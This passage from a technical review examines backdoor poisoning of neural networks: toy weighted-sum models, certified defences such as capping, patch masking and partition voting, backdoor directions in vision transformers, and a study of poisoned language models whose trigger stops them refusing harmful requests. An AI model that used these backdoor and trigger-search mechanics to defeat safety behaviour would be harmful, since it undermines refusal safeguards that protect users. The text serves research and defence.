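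Li and Liu also tested the trade-off on real images by varying the trigger's opacity with a training set of 6,000. For the digits, the smallest poison fraction that gave more than 95% success was 4% at full opacity and 7% at half opacity. For airplanes and birds, it was 3% and 4%. If the required strength were proportional to p^(−1/2), halving the strength would require four times as much poison; with p^(−1/4), it would require sixteen times as much. At a quarter of full opacity, even 10% poison gave a success rate below 1% on the digits. The small increase in required poison at half opacity, followed by failure at quarter opacity, looks more like a detection threshold than either power law.

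## Capping contributions so that one feature cannot decide

Capping each feature's contribution to the read-out can guarantee that a trigger that affects only a few features won't change the answer, however strong the trigger is. A plain weighted sum offers no such guarantee.

### The capped inequality

Suppose the read-out limits each feature's contribution to the range from −c to +c before adding them up. An attacker controls j of the features and can set them to any values. Let N be the natural sum after capping, and C the part of it that comes from those j features. The other features still supply N − C in favour of the source class, and the attacker's features can supply at most jc against it. The prediction is therefore safe when

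N − C > jc.

This condition does not depend on the test strength α or the trigger weight t. Since C is at most jc, N > 2jc is enough for any j features the attacker chooses. If the trigger uses only coordinates that are zero in clean inputs, C is zero and the condition is N > jc.

Capping each feature's contribution makes extra natural features useful again after maximum-margin training on mislabelled poison. Each of the k natural features contributes 1/k in that model, so a cap of 1/k applied after training leaves clean scores unchanged. The cap also limits a trigger on one separate coordinate to a contribution of 1/k, against a natural sum of 1.

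The protection fails if the trigger covers enough coordinates. With 25 natural features and a cap of 0.04, a trigger spread evenly over 12 coordinates contributes at most 0.48, which is too little to outweigh the natural features. A trigger spread over 26 can contribute 1.04, which is enough. The losses that Puli and colleagues used against shortcuts limit an example's total score rather than the contribution of any one feature, so they do not have the same effect as a cap.

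### Ten features and the cost in clean accuracy

Suppose one strong feature contributes 4 towards the class it indicates and is right on 97% of inputs. Nine weak features contribute 1 each and are each right on 70% of inputs. All ten features are right or wrong independently of one another. The attacker can take over any j of them and push each to the cap.

The table gives clean accuracy, counting half of all ties as correct, and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the inequality proves safe.

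| Cap c | Clean accuracy | Certified, j = 1 | Certified, j = 2 | Certified, j = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 44.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 71.4% | 19.1% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 45.5% | 19.1% |

For example, if seven of the ten features are right and the cap is 1, N is 7 − 3 = 4. Taking over one correct feature lowers the score from 4 to 2, which leaves the answer unchanged, while taking over two lowers it to 0, which is a tie.

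A cap of 4 does not reduce clean accuracy because no natural contribution exceeds it. A cap of 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.6 percentage points because the strong feature then counts no more than a weak one. Against an attacker who controls one feature, a cap of 1 certifies only slightly more inputs than a cap of 2, but against an attacker who controls two, it certifies more than twice as many as a cap of 2. Lowering the cap below 1 shrinks all ten contributions equally, so the results are the same as with a cap of 1.

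### Capping and masking evidence in images

To use this inequality on images, a defender needs a network in which a small patch affects few features. In ResNet-50, each location in the last feature map depends on a region 483 pixels wide, which is larger than the usual input image. BagNet is a similar network that processes the image in small overlapping windows, for example 17 pixels wide. It scores every class in each window, then adds up each class's scores across the windows.

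*Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) limits these local scores with the function tanh(0.05u − 1), which turns a local score u into a number between −1 and 1. If a patch touches j windows, the attacker can at worst push the true class to −1 and another class to +1 in each of them. The prediction is safe if the true class leads by more than 2j in the other windows. This is the capped inequality with c = 2, because each touched window can subtract at most 2 from that lead.

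Capping lowered clean accuracy, as it did with the ten features. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. A BagNet with 17-pixel windows was 95.9% accurate without a cap. With negative scores removed, its accuracy was 94.7% at a cap of 50 and 87.9% at a cap of 5. With 9-pixel windows, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 73.8% at a cap of 5. Xiang and colleagues explain that networks with small windows make fewer correct local predictions and depend on large scores from those few.

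PatchGuard removes suspicious evidence instead of capping it. It first sets negative local scores to zero. Then, for each class, it finds the block of windows with the most evidence for that class and deletes it. The block is large enough to contain every window that the patch can touch.

Let a be the evidence for a wrong class outside the patch, and e the evidence that the patch creates. The block that PatchGuard deletes contains at least as much evidence as the patch's own block, so at most a remains, however large e is. For the true class, the attacker can at worst erase the evidence under the patch, and PatchGuard then deletes another block. PatchGuard certifies the image if, for every patch position, the true class still has more evidence than the upper limit for any other class.

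The next table compares these methods with PatchCleanser (2022). Each entry gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The percentages in the headings show how much of the image the patch covers. ImageNet is a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Method | ImageNet, 2% patch | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% / 7.1% | 84.2% / 9.3% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.6% / 26.0% | 83.9% / 47.3% |
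| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9% / 62.1% | 98.7% / 89.1% |

PatchCleanser works with any classifier, so part of its advantage comes from using a better one. It covers parts of the image with masks, placed so that every possible patch is completely hidden by at least one of them. If the clean image receives the right label under every pair of masks, no patch can change the final answer. Once a mask hides the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so adding any second mask still gives the right label. A masked copy with a wrong label therefore changes to the right label when a second mask covers the patch.

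### Patch certificates since 2025

PatchCleanser still needs natural evidence in more than one place. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested it on 2,000 German traffic signs with a 2.4% patch. With a normally trained ResNet-50, it certified only 4.8% of the images, because one mask can hide the symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. With a smaller network, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

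Training ResNet-50 on masked images raised its certified accuracy to 60.0% but lowered its clean accuracy with the defence from 96.1% to 93.7%. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a 2% patch and only one round of masks. This figure is not a proven lower limit on accuracy under attack, because the argument for the guarantee has a gap. When the masked copies disagree, the method chooses a class that appears exactly as many times as there are masks covering the patch, and otherwise takes the majority. If a patch left one extra copy correctly labelled, the true class would appear once too often to meet the first rule, and a wrong majority could win.

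PatchCleanser's certificate also requires the clean image, but a deployed system may receive an image that already has a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, certify such inputs by checking combinations of up to four masks. On ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels wide, they reach 35.1% certified accuracy on attacked images. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies a weaker property, that the true class stays among the model's top few answers. It still certifies 29.9% to 57.3% of samples when the patch is 96 pixels wide.

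### Attackers outside a patch certificate

These certificates cover an attacker who adds one patch of limited size at test time, with any content and in any position. They do not cover a faint pattern blended over the whole image, which affects every window. *DetectorGuard* (2021) notes that PatchGuard's masking also gives only limited protection against several patches.

The proofs assume fixed weights and cover one image at a time, so they also apply to a model trained on poisoned data. But poisoned data can change the weights so that fewer images pass the check or the model misclassifies clean images. The accuracies above come from models trained on clean data.

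A cap on the last layer of an ordinary network is easier to defeat, because poisoned data can also corrupt the layers that compute the features. Those layers may learn to turn a small patch into large changes in many activations, which makes j large.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how much each training example can affect the prediction. The method divides the training set into m parts, trains one model on each, and predicts the class that gets the most votes from the models. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding or removing one example does not move any other to a different part.

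Suppose class A gets n_A votes and the runner-up, B, gets n_B. Adding or removing one training example changes one part, and so at most one model. At worst, that model switches from A to B, which reduces the gap by 2. After ρ such changes the gap is still at least n_A − n_B − 2ρ, so A wins if

ρ < (n_A − n_B)/2.

The condition is again N > 2jc, where N is the vote gap, j is the number of affected models and the cap c is one vote. If the system breaks ties in favour of A, N = 2jc is also safe.

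With 700 votes against 300, for example, the attacker cannot change the answer by adding up to 199 examples. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one that may belong to another part. The answer is therefore guaranteed to hold against only 99 altered examples.

Levine and Feizi give the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%, counted in added or removed examples.

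| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

Using more models raises the largest possible vote gap, but each model then learns from fewer examples. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 made the individual models so much worse that the certificate shrank. Nine images are also far fewer than the about 75 mislabelled images that Turner and colleagues needed for an effective backdoor on the same dataset. Poison that reaches most of the parts can corrupt most of the models, just as a trigger spread over many features can defeat a cap.

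The certificate compares the votes on one fixed input before and after poisoning. For a triggered image, it guarantees that a limited amount of poison did not change the answer, but it does not guarantee that the answer is right. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore says that the method protects against backdoors if the trigger would fail without poisoned training data. A certificate for the clean image does not cover the triggered one.

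### Certifying against poison and trigger together

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, combine the two methods. They train models on separate parts of the data and check whether each model's answer is safe from any trigger within a set size. A model that fails the check abstains, and the certificate assumes that the attacker controls its vote. If n₀ models abstain, and n_A and n_B now count only the votes that pass, the number of training changes that the ensemble tolerates is, apart from ties,

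(n_A − n_B − n₀)/2, rounded down.

This covers an attacker who both poisons the data and adds a trigger, within the two limits. In tests with *BadNets*, the attack's average success rate fell from 90.24% to 0.67%. On malware detection with another attack, it fell from 66.37% to 2.19%. These rates exclude wrong answers without a large enough certificate, so some of the improvement may come from the system declining to answer.

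*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) divides the features among the models instead of the examples. A trigger confined to j features then reaches at most j models, both in training and at test time. In one test with decision trees, accuracy fell from 88.1% with one model to 65.5% with 21, and the median certificate covered three features. If every model trains on all the labels, changing labels can still corrupt all of them. *TextGuard* (2023) similarly splits the words of each sentence into groups, and its guarantee covers sufficiently short triggers in both training and test sentences.

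*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves on the simple vote by using each part of the data in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds and the individual models learn as much as possible from few examples, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

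*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the assumption that one changed label always flips a model's vote. It calculates how resistant each model is to changed labels, and finds that a few robust models can give a stronger guarantee than many weak ones. The calculation applies only to very wide networks and to attacks that change labels, so it does not cover images poisoned with a trigger. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting to graphs, with each label or connection assigned to one part of the data.

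For language models, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested having 20 models vote on each token. The attack poisoned 10% of the human preference data used to train OLMo-1B, a small language model, to insert particular subjects, such as Starbucks, into its answers. Across six settings, the attack succeeded between 9.1% and 47.0% of the time against a single model, and at most 3.0% of the time against the vote.

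That result was measured against one attack and is not a certificate. With 10% of the data poisoned, most or all of the 20 parts probably contained poison. But each model was trained on only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples, which would weaken the attack if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data.

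## Whether deep networks add up features like the toy model

The inequality N > αt depends on three assumptions about the features inside a network. The first is that the trigger shifts the activations in the same direction for every input. The second is that this shift adds to the score, so an input with more natural evidence can withstand a stronger trigger. The third is that the natural features keep their values when the trigger is present. The earlier ResNet-18 experiment on training strength did not test any of these directly, because it did not examine the network's internal features.

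The last layer is a weighted sum, so if a trigger changes the last hidden layer's activations by Δ(x) on an input x, it changes the score by exactly θ·Δ(x). In the toy model this change is αt for every input, but in a deep network the earlier nonlinear layers produce Δ(x), so Δ(x) can depend on what else is in the picture.

### A direction for the trigger

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues looked for such a direction in image classifiers that split a picture into square patches. These networks represent each patch by a list of activations called a token. An extra "class token" collects information from the others and supplies the final prediction. At each layer, the researchers averaged the difference between an image's activations with the trigger and without it. This method requires knowing the trigger, so it is a research tool rather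 than a defence.

They then tested whether the direction causes the backdoor's behaviour. "Steering" adds the average difference to the activations of clean images at one layer, or subtracts it from those of triggered images. The researchers also removed the direction from the weights. If r is the direction, scaled to length one, they replaced each matrix W that writes into the tokens by

W − rrᵀW,

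so that the matrix can no longer write anything along r. The table gives averages over 33 models in which the original attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. In the steering rows, the first column refers to clean images with the direction added.

| Intervention | Images sent to the target class | Triggered images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 2.1% |
| Steering the class token | 67.6% | 21.3% |
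| Steering all tokens | 93.7% | 53.8% |
| Removing the direction from the weights | 6.7% | 64.7% |

Removing the direction lowered clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%. It brought the attack success rate below 5% for every attack except one that blends a faint picture over the whole image, and that attack's success rate stayed higher only on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. A single direction is therefore close to sufficient in most of these models. The weaker results for steering may mean that Δ(x) varies between images, but they may also arise because Karayalçin and colleagues did not tune the size of the added vector.

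The direction appears at different depths for different triggers. With a fixed pattern such as a corner patch, steering all tokens worked from the earliest layers, while steering only the class token worked in later layers, after the network had moved information about the trigger into it. Subtle changes to the whole image, such as a slight warping, reached the class token earlier. The researchers explain that every token can detect such a change on its own, whereas a patch needs a detector for its position. Some subtle triggers also differ from image to image, and one average vector did not fully reproduce them in the first layers. The toy model's trigger direction is thus the output of a detector the network has built, much like the squared feature in Seddik and Seddik's quadratic model, and need not match any fixed pattern of pixels.

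### Other triggers for the same backdoor

In the toy model, any pattern that shifts the activations along v has the same effect as the original trigger, however different it looks. Training a network to ignore one pattern may leave the weight t on that direction unchanged.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, searched for such alternative triggers in two kinds of convolutional network, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. They computed the backdoor direction d as the difference between the average features of triggered and clean images. Then, for each image separately, they looked for a small change that would maximise

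−(loss on the target label) + β(features · d),

where β sets how strongly the search favours movement along d. Each pixel value could change by at most 32 on a scale of 255.

On CIFAR-10, these changes made the networks classify 92% to 100% of images as the target class. The researchers then applied two published methods for repairing backdoored networks. Afterward, the original triggers worked on only 7% to 21% of images, but changes found by a new search on the repaired networks worked on 63% to 87%. Fine-tuning on triggered images with their correct labels gave a similar result for most attacks.

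This does not prove that all the alternative triggers used the backdoor. An ordinary search for the target class, without the term for d, succeeded on 94% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images with the same limit on pixel changes. Networks trained on clean data are also vulnerable to such searches, and the paper's main results do not give the guided search's success rate on an unpoisoned network. Some of the 63% to 87% may therefore come from ordinary weaknesses that repairing the backdoor would not remove.

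Another experiment tests the direction more directly. Abad and colleagues moved the features of 100 clean images along d, taking the distance that the trigger would have moved them as one unit. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% at the start to about 90% at 0.6 units and nearly 100% at one unit. Images differed most between 0.3 and 0.7 units, as they would if each had its own natural sum and so its own breaking strength. In a two-class toy model with a softmax output, the probability is

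1/(1 + e^(N − αt)),

which has the same S-shaped rise. If the features came from just before the read-out, though, softmax would produce a smooth curve whatever the earlier layers had done. The experiment also covers only one network with one patch.

### Language models and the direction for refusal

A defender who doesn't know the trigger may still know what behaviour the attacker wants. Earlier work found that language models represent refusing harmful requests largely along one direction, so a backdoor that stops a model from refusing might leave traces along it.

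In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues looked for these traces in six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the length of the refusal direction at each layer in clean and backdoored versions of each model. The lengths were almost identical in most of the models, and where they differed, the gap was too small to reveal a backdoor. The researchers conclude that the backdoor and the model's own direction for not refusing seem unrelated.

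Their search for the trigger supports this. One method adjusts the end of a prompt to make the model comply, and a variant also rewards movement of the refusal direction. The variant found more effective prompts, but neither method recovered the planted trigger. A third method, which also measures how a token changes the model's dependence on the weights that carry out refusal, recovered it 42% of the time.

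The measurements of length are weaker evidence because a direction can keep its length in a poisoned model and still be the one along which the trigger moves the activations. Comparing the activations with and without the trigger, as in the image experiments, would test whether this happens.

Hughes and colleagues also found that many tokens unrelated to the trigger made the backdoored models comply with harmful requests. In one model, Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only near the middle of the candidates. A possible explanation, based on the toy model, is that fine-tuning on poisoned examples lowered the sum of the natural features favouring refusal, so that even a small push towards compliance could exceed it.

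### Gradient angles and linearity

*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measures two properties of 14 attacks, which it calls orthogonality and linearity. These measurements don't test the toy model's assumptions, although the names suggest they do.

"Orthogonality" is the angle between two gradients with respect to all of the network's weights, one averaged over clean images and the other over triggered images. When the angle is 90 degrees, a very small training step on clean images leaves the loss on triggered images unchanged. The researchers treat angles of about 70 degrees as effectively orthogonal. "Linearity" is how well a straight-line fit predicts the changes in each layer's output when the researchers add random noise to the inputs of the neurons most involved in the backdoor. A score of 1 is a perfect fit.

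These are some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after 100 passes through the data.

| Attack | Trigger | Gradient angle | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.3° | 0.47 |
| BadNets | small patch | 78.8° | 0.99 |
| Blend | faint pattern over the whole image | 72.6° | 1.00 |
| SIG | fence-like stripes | 72.2° | 0.77 |
| WaNet | slight warping | 65.4° | 0.82 |
| Composite | a combination of ordinary features | 43.0° | 0.68 |

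The gradient angle is a different quantity from the angle between features. In the small model with 25 natural features and mislabelled poison of strength 5, the trigger is at right angles to the natural features, but the gradient angle is 135 degrees. Every clean example pulls the weights in the direction (1, …, 1, 0), every poisoned example pulls them in the direction (−1, …, −1, 5), and the cosine between these directions is −√(25/50).

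The angle does help to explain why backdoors survive clean training. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on poisoned data for 10 passes and then on clean data alone for 100. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Without a weight penalty, the toy model keeps its backdoor in the same way.

High linearity is consistent with a network adding up evidence, but doesn't prove that it does. The noise test makes small changes to inputs that already carry the trigger. A unit that the trigger has pushed far past its threshold also responds linearly to small changes, even if crossing the threshold cut off other evidence.

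Both scores are somewhat useful for predicting which defences work. Four methods of repairing a network all reduced BadNets' success rate to below 4% on CIFAR-10, but none reduced Composite's below 52.4%. Composite uses natural features as its trigger, so a defender cannot remove the trigger's weight without also disturbing normal classification.

### A trigger that works on one class only

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained networks so that the trigger would affect only one source class. With the trigger added, the networks classified 89% to 96% of images from that class as the target class, but only 1% to 4% of images from other classes. The trigger's effect therefore depended on the rest of the image, which might seem to rule out a weighted sum.

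But with more than two classes, a weighted sum can do the same thing. Suppose an image scores 10 for its true class and 0 for the others, and the trigger adds 0 to the score of the chosen source class, 14 to the target and 12 to every other class. An image from the source class then scores 10 for its true class and 14 for the target, so the attack succeeds. An image from any of these other classes scores 22 for its true class and 14 for the target, so the attack fails.

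### Blending as a vote between images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to testing whether natural content can outweigh a trigger. This defence blends each incoming image with many randomly chosen clean images and records the predictions. For an ordinary image, the predictions should vary across the blends. If nearly all the blends receive the same label, the original image probably carries a trigger that outweighs the other content.

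In their main example, Gao and colleagues poisoned 600 digit images by adding a square in the corner and labelling them 7. When they blended a clean 8 with other images, the network's predictions varied. When they added the square to the 8, the network predicted 7 for every blend. The defence measures this consistency by the entropy of the predictions, which is low when they agree. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, the defence missed less than 1% of triggered inputs overall. On CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, Gao and colleagues reported that it rejected no clean inputs and missed no triggered ones.

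Blending is a demanding test in the toy model. Let the attacked image have natural sum N, and the clean image blended with it N′. With equal weights on the two images, the trigger wins only if

αt > N + N′.

In the earlier five-feature example, a trigger contribution of 5.5 succeeds on every unblended image. When we blend the attacked image with another source-class image, the same trigger must outweigh up to ten features, and it succeeds on only 3.3% of blends. The contribution must exceed 10 to succeed on every blend. The triggers that Gao and colleagues detected were therefore much stronger than an attacker needs.

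Later tests produced very different numbers. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared eight attacks under the same conditions, with the threshold set so that the defence wrongly flagged 5% of clean images. The defence caught 99% of triggered images from an attack that optimises the trigger and the network together, but only 7% from the BadNets patch attack, where random flagging would have caught about 5%. The BadNets patch succeeded on more than 93% of unblended images. This fits the weighted sum, which predicts that a trigger that usually wins on one image loses its dominance in a blend.

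But a switch can fail the same test. One of the eight attacks adds a separate module to the network, which overwrites the answer if it recognises the trigger. Natural features cannot outweigh this module, but it needs an almost opaque trigger. With an 80% transparent trigger, its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 10.3%, about chance. The blending defence caught only 10% of its triggered images, presumably because blending fades the trigger and the module no longer recognises it. So when a trigger fails in a blend, either the natural features outweighed it or the network did not detect it.

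Other attacks avoid the defence in other ways. Gao and colleagues designed it for triggers that work on any input, so a trigger that works on only one source class does not meet its main assumption. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that 20 images had similar entropies with and without its trigger, and that the defence flagged none of them. This test is small, but like the larger comparison, it shows that the early error rates do not hold for later attacks.

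### A switch instead of a vote

The third assumption, that natural features keep their values, matters most for whether adding features helps. Consider a two-layer network in which the trigger inhibits every natural feature. Let z_i be the strength of feature i in favour of the true class, and let the natural sum be

N(α) = max(0, z₁ − Mα) + … + max(0, z_k − Mα),

where M is the strength of the inhibition. Once Mα exceeds every z_i, the natural sum is zero, however many features there are. Any positive trigger weight then decides the answer.

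If all the features have strength 1, the natural sum is k(1 − Mα) until it reaches zero. Setting this equal to αt gives a breaking strength of

1/(M + t/k).

The table compares this with the plain weighted sum, where M = 0. The trigger weight is 2 in both models.

| Natural features k | Breaking strength, vote (M = 0) | Breaking strength, switch (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.417 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 0.481 |
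| 100 | 50 | 0.495 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.4995 |

With the switch, the breaking strength never exceeds 1/M. Making individual features stronger would raise this limit, because the trigger has to inhibit the strongest one, but adding more features of the same strength would not.

Regularisation does not necessarily prevent a switch. Suppose the switch is a hidden unit with input weight a and output weight b. For a training trigger of strength τ to outvote k features of strength 1 through this unit, abτ must equal k, so the smallest possible a² + b² is 2k/τ. Inhibiting every feature instead takes k weights of 1/τ, with a total squared length of k/τ², plus a small vote to break the tie. The switch has the smaller penalty whenever τ is greater than ½, but gradient descent may not find it.

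If the trigger acts as a vote, it changes every input's target-class score by αt, so inputs with a larger natural sum N still score lower. If it acts as a complete switch, it changes the score by N + αt, which cancels the natural sum and gives all triggered inputs the same score. Plotting the change in score against N would therefore distinguish the two, with a slope of 0 for a vote, 1 for a complete switch and between 0 and 1 for partial inhibition.

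The existing evidence is less direct. In the vision transformers, removing the trigger's direction restored the correct answer for 64.7% of triggered images, so evidence for the true class was still recoverable in those cases. But removing the direction would also turn off a switch that depends on it. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap to clean accuracy comes at least partly from the trigger distorting the image. In the experiment that moved clean features along d, the shift alone produced the target class, so that network did not need to switch anything off after that layer.

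Pang and colleagues compared the most active neurons in the last hidden layer for clean and triggered inputs. They divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one list and subtracted the result from 1. In a clean network this measure was 0.03, so the trigger hardly changed which neurons were most active. In backdoored networks it was between 0.54 and 0.65, so only about half to two thirds of the neurons on one list were also on the other. A natural neuron can drop off the list because the trigger inhibits it or because other neurons overtake it while its own value stays the same.

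### Rescaling and shared directions

Many networks rescale their activations, and the effect depends on where this happens. Dividing all the activations just before the read-out by the same positive number divides both N and αt by that number, so with no bias the inequality stays the same.

When a network rescales its features before a nonlinear layer, a strong trigger can remove the natural features from the sum. Suppose that 25 natural features of size 1 and a trigger of strength α are all at right angles to one another, and that the network divides them by the length of the full vector, √(25 + α²). The next layer passes on only the part of each feature above 0.1. Without the trigger, each natural feature has the value 0.2, so all 25 contribute. At α = 8.66 the length reaches 10, each natural feature falls to 0.1, and their sum becomes zero, even though no weight connects the trigger to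 them. Transformers rescale each token in roughly this way throughout the network. Batch normalisation, which ResNet-18 uses, applies fixed constants after training, so it doesn't let a trigger in an image shrink that image's other features.

Features can also interfere because they share directions. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, and their directions then cannot all be at right angles. If φ_j is the direction of natural feature j and v is the trigger's, measuring the activations along v gives

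α + x₁(φ₁·v) + x₂(φ₂·v) + ….

All the terms after α are interference. In a layer with 512 activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√512, or 0.044. If 32 features of size 1 are active, their interference has a standard deviation of about √(32/512) = 0.25.

This supplies the natural variation that an unused direction lacks. In the earlier two-coordinate model, that much variation along the trigger direction roughly halved the attack success rate. The trigger also changes the measured value of every natural feature that overlaps with it, which may help or hinder the attack. Training can reduce both effects by encoding the trigger along a direction that clean inputs barely use. Abad and colleagues describe clean features outside the target class as thinly spread along the backdoor direction, which is consistent with this.

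### Shortcuts in linear and nonlinear models

Even if a deep network adds up features at the end, it may weight them differently than a linear model does. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues) separates two reasons a model might use a feature. "Predictivity" is how often the feature indicates the right label, and "availability" is how easily the model can extract it from the input.

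One study generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often but had a larger amplitude. It measured how much more a trained model relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier would. Linear models showed little excess reliance. Adding a single hidden layer with a common nonlinear activation function was enough to cause excess reliance, and deeper networks showed more. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature, nonlinear networks could rely more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

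ResNet-18 gave similar results on synthetic images in which the two features were the colours of a circle and a square. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable predictor. Hermann and colleagues also prove, for an approximation to very wide two-layer networks, that this bias occurs with the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, but not with linear units.

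The result seems to conflict with the experiment of Puli and colleagues, where logistic regression relied heavily on a large shortcut. The difference is probably in the data. The logistic regression could memorise the exceptions to the shortcut through their noise, but every input in the synthetic data of Hermann and colleagues is the sum of just two feature vectors, with no noise to memorise.

A bright patch is a highly available feature, so these results suggest that a linear model may underestimate how much weight a deep network gives to a trigger. But none of the experiments involved a backdoor. A trigger also perfectly predicts the label in mislabelled poison, so a network can learn to use it without any excess preference for available features.

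### When the strongest feature still loses

The relative strength of the trigger and natural features also affects how a defender could find poisoned examples. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can separate triggers from natural features without assumptions, and they propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one training example with that feature raises the model's average margin on other examples that have it. They argue that if a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would itself make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

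They tested this in eight settings on CIFAR-10, covering both mislabelled and correctly labelled poison. In each setting, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data, usually half of it, and estimated how each training example affected the margins. In seven settings, a random poisoned example had a higher estimated trigger strength than a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, where 5% of the training set was poisoned, this happened 60.9% of the time.

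The exception arose because each network was trained on half of the training set, which already contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The soft-margin model behaves the same way once it has fitted all the poison. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained each network on 30% of the data instead, the figure rose to 99.3%.

They then removed the most suspicious 10% of the training examples (20% in the eighth setting) and trained new networks. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

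The strongest single feature can be outweighed by the others combined. In the small model with 25 natural weights of 0.04 and a trigger weight of 0.4, the trigger has ten times the weight of any natural feature, but together the natural features outweigh it at any strength below 2.5. A real network behaved similarly in one of the eight settings. With correctly labelled poison in 1.5% of the training set, the trigger's strength separated poisoned from clean examples 99.9% of the time, but the network classified 75.6% of triggered images correctly, compared with 86.9% of clean ones.
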